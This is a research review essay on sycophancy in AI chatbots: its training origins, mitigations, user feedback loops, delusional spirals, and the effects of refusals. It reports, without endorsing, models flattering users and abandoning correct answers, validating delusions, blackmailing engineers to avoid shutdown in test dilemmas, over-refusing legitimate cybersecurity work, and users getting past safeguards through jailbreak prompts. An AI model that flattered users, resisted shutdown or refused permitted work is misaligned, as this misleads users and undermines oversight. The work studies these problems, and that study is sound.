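Ratings can't explain all sycophancy if models show it before anyone trains them on ratings. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) looked for sycophancy in 13 versions of open models from five families. Some were base models, which have learned only to continue text. Others had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, or later training on preferences between answers.

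The team gave these models multiple-choice questions and added claims such as "I think the answer is B". Most earlier studies counted how often a model changed its answer. That number depends both on how far the claim moves the model and on how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. Yao and colleagues separated the two. Let p₀ stand for the model's probabilities before the claim. Then

gap₀ = log p₀(own answer) − log p₀(suggested answer)

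The "push" is how much the claim reduces this gap. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and a wrong one 20%, a gap of 1.1 when measured as the natural log of their ratio. When a user suggests the wrong answer, the probabilities become 30% and 50%. The gap has shifted by 1.6 toward the wrong answer, and the model switches. After further training, the model gives the correct answer 96% and the wrong one 2%, a gap of 3.9. The same suggestion now shifts the gap by 2.5, but the correct answer remains more likely, so the model keeps it. The model looks less sycophantic on a test that counts changed answers, even though the user's claim influenced it more.

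Training after the base stage made models much firmer, widening the gap between their top two answers by a factor of roughly two to twenty. But every base model was already influenced by claims in the question, and more by a professor's than by an unreliable stranger's. In ten comparisons between kinds of claim, repeated across models and datasets, the difference went in the same direction in the finished model and its base model in 196 of 200 cases. Mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement, so some of this influence isn't deference.

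When users replied to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers, but every model with further training gave up correct answers more often than its base model did. Even on the 20% of questions where they had been most certain, the finished models gave up between 6% and 52% of their correct answers. Models with further training switched even more often when the user suggested a specific wrong answer after the model had answered. They did so on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the suggestion came with the question.

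The models already gave in this way after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. In the Tülu-3 family, the problem was worst at that stage and preference training reduced it, while in OLMo-2 it grew at every stage. Preference training can therefore reduce or worsen the problem, depending on the recipe. Human approval might still contribute indirectly, because supervised examples sometimes come from existing models, which may have learned to please raters. Yao and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

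Other 2026 studies trace sycophancy to other stages of training. Yao and colleagues describe two of them in their review. Genadi and colleagues found that small base models gave up their answers about half the time when challenged without any argument, while Blank and colleagues found that most of the increase in sycophancy came with preference training. Such studies have tested base models in different ways, and the format may strongly affect the results because base models haven't been trained to hold a conversation. Yao's team used short multiple-choice exchanges and mostly tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their results don't measure praise for bad ideas or encouragement of impulsive plans, which were the main complaints about GPT-4o.

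The evidence supports the view that models pick up some deference from ordinary text and more from later training, and that ratings can then amplify these tendencies. This fits what happened when OpenAI rolled back the April update, which undid an increase in sycophancy but left the sycophancy that came from elsewhere. The most recent GPT-4o, which OpenAI tested alongside GPT-5 months later, still scored 0.145 for sycophancy. Only the sycophancy that the rating signal added counts as harm that the signal created.

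### Telling a model not to be sycophantic

The easiest fix is to tell the model not to be sycophantic. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) tested this in *SWAY* on six models, including versions of Claude, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. They took 500 debate questions with no agreed answer, such as whether video games make children smarter, and added a phrase to each suggesting that the answer was yes or no. They used the same method for moral disputes and for choices between two written answers.

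Their score compares how often a model says yes under the two suggestions:

S = log₁₀ [P(yes, when the user suggests yes) / P(yes, when the user suggests no)]

If a model says yes 60% of the time after one suggestion and 30% after the other, its score, S, is about 0.3. A score of zero means the suggestion makes no difference, and a negative score means the model tends to contradict the user. The phrases add no evidence, so a model has no good reason to change its answer. Most scores were positive, and they generally rose as the user sounded more certain.

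The researchers then added an instruction that included the words "Do not be sycophantic" to the debate questions. It reduced sycophancy in some models but increased it in Llama 4 Scout. Claude Haiku 4.5 over-corrected and became more likely to contradict the user. Bhalla and Gligorić also list Claude Opus 4.6 as over-correcting, but elsewhere they describe its score as approaching zero without reaching it, so the evidence of over-correction is clearer for Haiku. The instruction helped least when users sounded most certain, which is when sycophancy was strongest.

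A longer prompt with ten worked examples worked much better. In each example, the model considered what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite, then what it would say with no suggestion, before answering. In half the examples, the final answer agreed with the user, so the prompt didn't simply teach disagreement. Llama's score at medium certainty fell from 0.97 to 0.07. In a further test on 100 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still changed its answers in response to real evidence.

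But this prompt also made Haiku contradict users even more. When users sounded certain, its score was −0.37, meaning that it said yes less than half as often when the user suggested yes as when the user suggested no. Such over-correction is harmful too, because users who are right get needless disagreement. The tests allowed only yes-or-no answers to contested questions, so they don't show how either prompt would affect a long personal conversation. But they give developers a good reason to measure contradiction as well as agreement, since a test that looks only for agreement would count Haiku as a success.

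### More safety instructions, with opposite results in two languages

For the 16-language paper, Fukui put ten AI agents in a simulated residential facility where an authority figure became increasingly coercive over 15 turns. Fukui instructed some of the agents to refuse harmful activities and protect vulnerable people. The first experiment tested five shares of instructed agents, from none to all, with 15 runs per share in each of two languages, English and Japanese, for a total of 150 runs.

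Fukui designed the index used to measure the outcome. It adds the scores for private monologue and sexual content and subtracts the score for protective speech, using keyword lists to identify sexual and protective speech. In English, groups in which every agent had the instruction scored 1.84 standard deviations lower than groups without it (95% interval 1.06 to 3.24 lower), a large improvement by this measure. In Japanese, they scored 0.77 standard deviations higher (interval 0.06 to 1.92 higher), a result compatible with almost no effect.

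Fukui attributes the difference to the kind of protection agents offered. About 89% of protective remarks in Japanese appealed to group harmony, compared with 41% in English, where agents more often defended a particular person or proposed a change in procedure. An agent who asks everyone to support one another may sound protective while leaving the coercion unchallenged. Fukui suggests that this is a group version of sycophancy. But appeals to harmony made up almost the same share of protective remarks in Japanese groups without the instruction, so the instruction didn't create that habit.

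Other results from the same experiment make the backfire less certain. By one measure, the instruction helped. When the authority figure tried to enforce silence, Japanese groups refused 74% of the time if every agent had the instruction and 52% if none did. The index also counts private monologue as a sign of disorder, but the monologue could reflect discomfort with the coercion. A keyword for sexual content may appear in an objection as well as in an agreement.

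The paper's abstract describes all four studies as preregistered, meaning the researcher publicly fixed the plan in advance, but according to the methods section, this first study was exploratory and not preregistered. Its original hypotheses failed, and the reversal between languages was unexpected. A second study of 1,174 runs in 16 languages found the expected reduction in eight languages and either an increase or no effect in the other eight. In 80 more runs with three model families, the benefit in English appeared in all three, but the backfire in Japanese depended on the model. These results can't establish that Japanese itself makes safety instructions backfire.

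### Training that carried over to new situations

Some fixes have improved behaviour well beyond the cases used in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes efforts at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to reduce serious misconduct by AI agents in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers did not measure sycophancy, but they also faced the difficulty of fixing a behaviour rather than just improving a test score.

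Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the AI behaving well in situations closely resembling the test. Misconduct on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, misconduct fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training so close to the test did not reduce misconduct on separate automated audits. They warn that such training can make misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Something similar happened with the safety data in the experiment on simulated ratings.

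Ordinary advice conversations worked better than test-like examples. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight, and the AI gave a careful answer that followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like examples. The conversations also improved behaviour on the wider audits, even though the AI in them never faced a dilemma of its own.

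The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles better, misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%. In separate experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the principles and on stories of AIs behaving well, which cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. The documents' benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tested the same idea on small models, using a formatting rule, concern for animals and resistance to shutdown, and found that behaviour transferred better when the training included reasons.

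The advice conversations may be relevant to sycophancy because the best answer often had to question what the user wanted to do. A model that learned to do this well might also resist praising a bad plan, but the researchers report no test of that. They ran a limited set of tests on Anthropic's own models and don't fully understand why some of the methods work. They also say these methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit rewards if its training encouraged that. If users' ratings continued to reward flattery, teaching the model why honesty matters would probably not be enough, and the developer would still have to change the reward.

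## Does an agreeable chatbot lead users to seek more agreement?

The rating signal changed GPT-4o itself, but a different feedback loop could change the user. For example, someone tells a chatbot that a colleague is plotting against them, the chatbot validates the suspicion, and the person becomes more certain. They return with a stronger claim, perhaps that the whole office is involved, and the chatbot validates that too.

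An agreeable chatbot could lead users to seek more agreement within one long conversation, where earlier messages shape later answers, or over many conversations, if users return because the chatbot agreed. In both cases, agreement has to make users more confident or more eager to return, and what they say next has to lead the chatbot to agree again. Most studies test only one of these two effects.

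### A rational user can still spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether the loop could mislead even a perfectly logical person. Their simulated user wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous and starts out undecided, at 50%. In the simulation, vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

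1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, such as the day's news stories. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it accurately.
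4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how far evidence should shift a belief. She assumes that the chatbot chose the evidence impartially.

Each reply multiplies or divides her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. One reply suggesting that vaccines are dangerous raises her belief that they are from 50% to 60%, and a second raises it to 69%. She then voices that belief more often, so a sycophantic chatbot supports it more often.

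Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic spiral as a conversation in which the user reaches at least 99% confidence in the false view within 100 rounds. To get there, the user needs 12 more replies favouring the false view than the true one. The researchers raised π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and simulated 10,000 conversations at each value. With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), fewer than 1% of conversations spiralled, because only a very unlucky run of evidence can take a user that far. The rate was significantly higher even at a π of 0.1, and it reached 50% at a π of 1.

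It stops at 50% because a fully sycophantic chatbot's replies depend only on what the user says and carry no information about vaccines. She ends up certain of one view or the other, and each is equally likely because she started undecided. The chatbot's support for the opinion she happens to voice first makes her more likely to voice it again, and under these settings she ends up certain of that opinion about 74% of the time.

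The researchers also simulated a chatbot that invents evidence at random instead of in the user's favour. It misled some users too, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every π above zero. Random errors don't depend on the user's opinion, so this comparison isolates the effect of the loop.

### Truthful chatbots and warned users

One safeguard is to stop the chatbot from making things up. Chandra and colleagues tested a sycophantic chatbot that can report only true evidence but chooses which of two pieces to mention. The two pieces point in opposite directions in 48% of rounds, so in those rounds it can choose which view to support. If π is 1 and the user voices the false view, she sees evidence for it 64% of the time, compared with 40% from an impartial chatbot. Once she is more than about 71% sure of the false view, the next reply is more likely to strengthen her belief than to weaken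 it.

Truthfulness still lowers the risk. In 36% of rounds, both pieces point to the truth and the chatbot has to report one of them, which gives the user a chance to recover. But spirals became more common as π rose, and the increase was significant even at π = 0.1.

A developer who measured only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) would give this chatbot a perfect score, because every reply would pass a fact-check. The user could still end up certain of something false. A better test would check whether the chatbot chooses different facts depending on the user's opinion, much as Bhalla and Gligorić compared answers to the same question under opposite suggestions.

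Another safeguard is to warn users. In this version, the user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often, so she has to estimate this frequency, π, along with the truth about vaccines. If the replies nearly always match her opinions, she infers that π is high and discounts them. The warning greatly reduced spirals. But when the chatbot could invent evidence and π was between 0.1 and 0.5, spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. From 0.6 upwards, spirals became less common because the flattery was easier to detect.

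A warned user is most at risk from a chatbot that flatters her only some of the time, because she has good reason to believe part of what it tells her. In the model, a developer's partial fix that cut the flattery rate π from 0.8 to 0.4 would therefore increase spirals among warned users.

The two safeguards can also interfere with each other. Warned users spiralled more often with the truthful chatbot than with the one that could invent evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is harder to detect when a chatbot selects truths than when it fabricates evidence. Warned users of the truthful chatbot still spiralled less often than unwarned users did, but more often than users of an impartial chatbot once π reached 0.2.

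Two real cases suggest that suspecting a chatbot of sycophancy doesn't always protect people. Eugene Torres came to believe that he was living in a false universe, and Allan Brooks came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. According to Chandra and colleagues, transcripts show that both men began to have this suspicion but kept spiralling.

The model is highly simplified. It has one yes-or-no question and two pieces of equally strong evidence per round, and the researchers chose the numbers arbitrarily, though they report that the main patterns don't depend strongly on them. The user never asks a friend or a doctor and never leaves before the hundredth round. The value of π for a real product is also unclear. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% for leading AI models, but it comes from a study of how models respond to users' rebuttals, not how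 they select evidence.

The model's main limitation here is that the simulated user doesn't seek agreement. She only says what she believes, and the chatbot agrees. The model shows how validation could make someone more certain, but not whether it would lead them to seek more of it.

### More history, more agreement

Real chatbots can become more agreeable as their history with a user grows. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), 38 US college students used a study chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, with and without a student's history. The requests were adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

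The history was either the student's full conversation or a memory profile, meaning a short summary of facts about the student. The table shows the share of sycophantic replies without any history and the percentage-point change with each type of history.

| Model | No history | Full conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
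| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The students may not have caused these increases. The researchers gave the models the memory profiles along with an instruction to personalise their answers, and that instruction may explain much of the effect. Even unrelated conversations with no information about the student raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama, 9 in Gemini and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. Some models apparently become more agreeable just because the input is longer.

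The results were different when Jain and colleagues asked two of the models to explain possible government policies. Including a student's conversation history brought the explanations closer to that student's views only if the model could infer those views accurately.

This means a user in the loop may get more agreement without escalating. The same complaint about a flatmate could get a balanced answer in the first week and an approving one in the third. A test that starts every conversation from scratch would miss the change. But the sample was small, the students talked to only one model, and all five models date from 2025. The result for GPT 5.1 also suggests that developers can avoid the problem.

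### Do people become surer, or just more comfortable?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments, with 2,405 people in total, on how sycophantic replies affect users. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where most people would say they were at fault, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot for eight turns.

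After the live conversation, people in the sycophantic group rated themselves 25% more in the right than those in the critical group did, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effect on how right people felt was larger in the imagined disputes, at 43% and 62%.

People also rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the model more. In both the live chats and one of the imagined-dispute experiments, they said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", although it was only taking their side. If people mistake agreement for independent judgment, they have little reason to discount it, much like the unwarned user in the simulations.

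These results support two links of the loop, but the study compared approval with criticism. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral chatbot because, when they tried neutral replies, people often read them as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people less sure of themselves and less keen to return. Participants also reported their intentions straight after one exchange, and the researchers didn't observe whether they came back.

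A longer trial that did include a neutral chatbot had different results for certainty. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, divided 1,364 people among a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one and no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Their certainty about their views stayed flat or fell slightly, and didn't differ significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups.

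The feeling of being understood did grow, and it grew faster with the sycophantic chatbot. People in that group also became almost as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. This shift appeared early and lasted for the whole trial, so it looks more like a one-time change than an escalating one.

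In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

The evidence that agreement makes a chatbot attractive is stronger than the evidence that it makes people increasingly certain. If people come back for comfort, correcting the chatbot's facts would do little to weaken the loop. But the effect may be stronger in real products than in the trial. Ibrahim and colleagues set the schedule, so participants couldn't show their attachment by talking to the chatbot more often. The chatbot also forgot everything between conversations. One with memory might have grown more agreeable over the three weeks, as some of the models in the student experiment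 did.

### Conversations that ended in delusions

The experiments involve mild effects in ordinary people. The best evidence on severe cases comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The researchers read samples and developed 28 codes, such as a user expressing a delusional belief or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. A language model then applied the codes to all the messages. It agreed with the majority of human raters on 78% of the 560 coding decisions checked.

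More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way. In 37.5%, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas were very significant. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, often about scientific breakthroughs or about the chatbot being conscious. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after such messages, though people who were already absorbed may have been more likely both to write them and to keep talking.

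The sample can't be used to estimate how common such spirals are. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, journalists referred others, and Moore and colleagues left out logs that didn't appear to show delusions. They also had no comparison group of ordinary users, so they can't rule out that the chatbots were just as sycophantic with millions of people who never became deluded.

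Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the order of messages in logs from the same 19 people to look for a feedback loop between user and chatbot. Their statistical model uses earlier delusional messages, whose influence fades over time, to predict whether each message will endorse a delusion. The full version includes the user's and chatbot's effects on each other and on their own later messages. Removing the chatbot's effect on the user made the predictions clearly worse.

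On average, a chatbot's earlier delusional messages raised the odds of the user writing one by nearly half. They also roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot would endorse another delusion. The strongest immediate effect was the user's on the chatbot, but half of it faded in less than one turn. Once a chatbot had accepted a delusion, it tended to stay with it even without new encouragement. Being able to back out later may therefore matter more than resisting the user's first strange claim.

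A rival explanation is that people who are already vulnerable seek out these conversations, and that their delusions would have developed in much the same way without a chatbot. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. A chatbot's message may help predict the user's next message because both reflect something else, such as the user's worsening mental state. Only an experiment could settle the question, and the researchers consider it unethical to try to produce severe delusions.

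This explanation has some support. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026), the philosophers Nielsen and Osler argue that long conversations with a sycophantic chatbot could gradually cut people off from the reality they share with others. They also argue that so-called AI psychosis is mostly "old wine in new bottles", because people had grandiose, persecutory and romantic delusions long before chatbots. Psychiatrists described a patient's delusion about an "influencing machine" in 1919. But a chatbot can still make a familiar kind of delusion worse by encouraging it.

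Reddit posts also suggest that vulnerable people are drawn to agreement. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 in a forum about ChatGPT. People who valued ChatGPT's validation often described trauma, low self-esteem or a lack of support from others, and some credited it with saving their lives.

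Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned which participants received agreement, so self-selection can't explain their results. The effect also remained after they controlled for personality, attitudes to AI and other traits. There is no comparable evidence for severe delusions, where self-selection and the chatbot's agreement may both play a part. If isolated people are more likely to seek validation, and validation then strengthens their beliefs, the people most at risk would also be the most exposed to this loop.

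### What users do when they notice

People easily recognise strong flattery when asked to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones, a very large difference. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were less alert to flattery about their own disputes.

People who notice sycophancy react to it in widely different ways. Some of the Reddit users described by Noshin and colleagues wrote instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them, skimmed past the compliments, switched to other chatbots or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. Others welcomed the flattery. By a rough word count, about 9.5% of the discussion was negative about sycophancy or related behaviour and about 10% was positive. People who post about ChatGPT on Reddit are probably more aware of the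 problem than most users, so the balance could be different elsewhere.

Noticing sycophancy also doesn't guarantee a better answer. Some participants in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), which studied novices solving problems with a chatbot, described repeatedly asking "are you sure?" as the replies became more sycophantic. Yao and colleagues found that models often treat this question as an objection and abandon correct answers, so it is a poor way to check an answer.

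### Do users learn that pushing works?

A chatbot sometimes agrees only after a user objects to its first answer. If objecting works, users might learn to do it sooner or more forcefully, and some might try emotional pressure or manipulation. Each concession would then lead to more pressure. This loop requires both that models give in and that users change their behaviour as a result.

Models do give in to pressure, but more pressure doesn't necessarily make them give in more often. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight models by pushing an answer on them up to three times. When the user only repeated the answer, the models had adopted it by the end in 15.0% of cases, compared with 13.2% for emotional appeals and 12.9% for fallacious arguments. Across all the wordings, 84% of the concessions that lasted to the end first appeared after the first push, 9% after the second and 7%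 after the third.

If plain repetition followed the same pattern, the first objection would succeed in about one case in eight, and the third in only about one in a hundred. A user who learned from these results would object once and then stop. So the experiment gives little reason to expect users to learn to escalate, at least with these models and tasks. They could still learn from a single easy success to object more often.

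There is very little evidence that an agreeable chatbot changes how users behave. No published experiment appears to have given some people a chatbot that backs down and others one that holds firm, then compared how hard each group pushes in a later conversation. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), a theoretical account of how people and chatbots adapt to each other, holds that users learn which phrasings work and how to get around a chatbot's limits. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure what users do after a chatbot gives in.

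The nearest experimental evidence comes from *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), which tested interfaces that deliberately make a chatbot less convenient to use. Some participants got around the restrictions, including one who added long strings of repeated letters to a message. People evidently experiment with a chatbot to get the behaviour they want. But these participants were working around a fixed rule, and the study didn't test whether concessions from the chatbot encouraged them to push harder.

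One of the 19 people in the chat logs came closer to showing the suspected loop. This person asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, and the chatbot wrote one. The person then pasted it into several new conversations and kept refining it. The chatbot's concession led to further attempts to get past a safeguard, but this is a single case from a group selected for having been harmed.

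Other users have learned how easily a chatbot can be led and use that knowledge to get less agreement. One Reddit user quoted by Noshin and colleagues noticed getting alarming answers after asking whether bananas cause allergic reactions and mentioning feeling unwell after eating one. The user now asks ChatGPT neutral questions about a food's benefits and drawbacks, so that the wording doesn't reveal which answer they want. No study appears to have measured whether people more often use this knowledge to get honest answers or to get the answers they want.

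## Do refusals drive users to less safe tools?

A user who can't get an answer from a chatbot can keep asking, give up or try a different tool. Critics of strict safeguards argue that refusals push so many people towards less safe tools that total harm increases.

The argument depends on four claims: refusals put people off the first tool, some of those people take the request elsewhere, the other tool is less safe for that request, and the added harm exceeds the harm that refusals prevent. Researchers have good evidence for the first claim from chat logs, but mostly individual cases for the second. Nobody appears to have measured whether the added harm exceeds the harm prevented.

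### How often models refuse legitimate work

People with real work to do have a strong reason to look elsewhere after a refusal, and refusals are common in cybersecurity. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an officially approved cyber defence competition. Models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, from 6.6% for an open-source model to 19.5% for one with a stronger focus on safety. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of requests that meant the same thing without those words. Telling the model that the work was authorised did not remove the difference.

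Newer models still refuse whole categories of security work. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten models on 1,290 requests, some for analysing a flaw and others for code that demonstrates or exploits it. Five of the seven closed models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused every request for either kind of code. The refused requests included 157 that the benchmark classifies as lower-risk. Each of the five answered between 38% and 72% of all lower-risk requests.

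Users also complain that certain words set off the safeguards. Matt Suiche, a security specialist quoted in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said that just asking for secure code could get a user moved to an older model.

A model can refuse a request on one attempt and accept it on another. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security tasks in two or three runs out of five. This randomness frustrates users, but it gives researchers a way to measure the effects of a refusal.

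### Do refused users stop or try again?

Comparing refused users with everyone else would be misleading, because models mostly refuse risky requests, and people who send risky requests tend to have short conversations whatever the reply. Refused users of Koala-13B, an older open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation, but the gap shrank to 3 points when Kireyev adjusted for what people had asked.

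The RAW method makes this adjustment by treating the model's randomness as a natural experiment. It has four steps:

1. Take conversations from public chat logs and keep those whose first message an automated moderation tool scores as at least slightly risky.
2. Use a language model to label each first reply as a refusal or not.
3. Record whether the user then sent another message.
4. Compare refused conversations with answered ones that began with nearly the same request.

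In the log for one version of GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, the same request for a cartoon episode about hypnosis appears ten times. The model refused nine times and wrote the episode once. Since the wording was identical, the one different result was probably due to chance.

Close matches like this are too rare to give precise results on their own. The main estimate therefore uses all the risky conversations with a given model, along with two predictions for each request. One is *m*, the chance that the user would continue after getting an answer, and the other is *e*, the chance that the model would refuse. If *Y* is 1 when the user continued and 0 when the user stopped, the average effect of a refusal on the people who received one is

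[Σ over refused (*Y* − *m*) − Σ over answered (*e*/(1 − *e*))(*Y* − *m*)] / number refused

The first sum compares what refused users did with what they would probably have done if the model had answered. The second corrects for errors in that prediction, giving the most weight to answered requests that the model could easily have refused. In one of the refused cartoon conversations, the predicted chance of continuing was 29%. The user stopped, so the conversation contributes −0.29. The user who got the episode also stopped, despite a predicted chance of 37%. This suggests the predictions were too high for such requests, so the correction adds back about 0.37.

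Kireyev applied the method to 15 models. Four of them appeared in two sets of conversations, which made 19 combinations of model and users. Thirteen of these had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those 13, a refusal significantly reduced the chance that the user would continue, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

The drop was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. It was 13.4 points for the November 2023 version and 9.8 points for the January 2024 version. The drop also depended on who was using the model. After a refusal by GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points in a sample of general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample chosen to contain riskier requests.

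People who sent risky requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly tried again after a refusal. Refusals raised their chance of continuing by an estimated 8.2 percentage points, though the uncertainty range includes no effect. Of the non-blank messages they sent after a refusal, 78% repeated or escalated the request, and about 17% used jailbreak tactics, compared with 5% after an answer. Blank messages made up 41% of all their follow-ups. These made the model try again and often produced the content it had just refused. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the increase fell to 1.9 points, which suggests that a core of persistent people caused most of it.

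These results depend on the assumption that nothing else separates refused requests from similar answered ones. For six of the 13 estimates, a hidden difference would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result, but a smaller one could overturn others. The models are also old now. Some of the data comes from April to August 2023, and the newest model in the study is GPT-4.1 mini, from 2025. The logs come from free research sites that attracted enthusiasts and testers, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a commercial product.

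Users who leave a chat also may not have switched tools. Someone who sends no further message may have given up, opened a new conversation on the same site, searched the web or downloaded an uncensored model, and the study's data don't distinguish between these. Users who stay and argue may still go elsewhere later. The share of refused users who take their request to another tool could therefore be higher or lower than the drop of 3 to 17 points.

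### What users dislike about refusals

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed almost 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people send one request to two models and vote for the better reply. The paper distinguishes ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or morality, from technical refusals, which cite something the model can't do, such as looking up today's gold price. It also distinguishes both from disclaimers, where the model raises a concern but still attempts the task.

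| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Voters preferred an ethical refusal to a normal answer only 4% of the time. But answers with an ethical warning did as well as normal ones, so people seem to mind the missing help more than the mention of ethics. Voters were more tolerant of refusals when the request was clearly sensitive, or when the refusal was detailed and addressed the request. The comparison doesn't adjust for differences between the requests that lead to each kind of reply, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the RAW results.

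Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Let Them Down Easy!*, an experiment on wording. They had 480 people in the United States judge 3,840 replies to ambiguous requests. They assigned each person an innocent or malicious motive to imagine, such as collecting classic jokes for a book or looking for jokes to turn against a group. The replies came in five styles: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of related help, a general answer without usable details, and a full answer.

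People liked full answers best, whatever their imagined motive. Among the alternatives, the general answer had the smallest negative effect on measures such as satisfaction and willingness to use the model again, less than half that of a flat refusal. Flat refusals did worst on willingness to use the model again, which was the experiment's closest measure of whether people would leave. But participants were playing a role and judging prewritten replies, and nobody observed which tool they used afterwards.

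General answers also have a drawback, because the researchers designed them to seem cooperative while staying vague and not mentioning that anything was missing. A person who asks about a drug dose and gets such an answer might not realise that it leaves out the important part. Saying openly what the model won't provide could avoid that problem, though it might also lose some of the goodwill.

Some people may prefer a wrong answer to none. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a series of 18 replies. On average, they were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. These refusals cited missing or conflicting information, not safety, but the result suggests that a less reliable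 tool can attract users by always answering.

Developers have been slow to adopt the wording that people prefer. Zheng and colleagues found that nine models rarely gave general answers to risky requests, and that the automated scoring systems used in training often ranked such answers last. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch found that AI graders rate ethical refusals more favourably than people do. Developers who rely on such graders could train models to refuse in ways that users dislike. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 fairly recent models. When the models refused, they mostly did so explicitly and condemned the request on moral grounds.

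### Evidence that people go elsewhere

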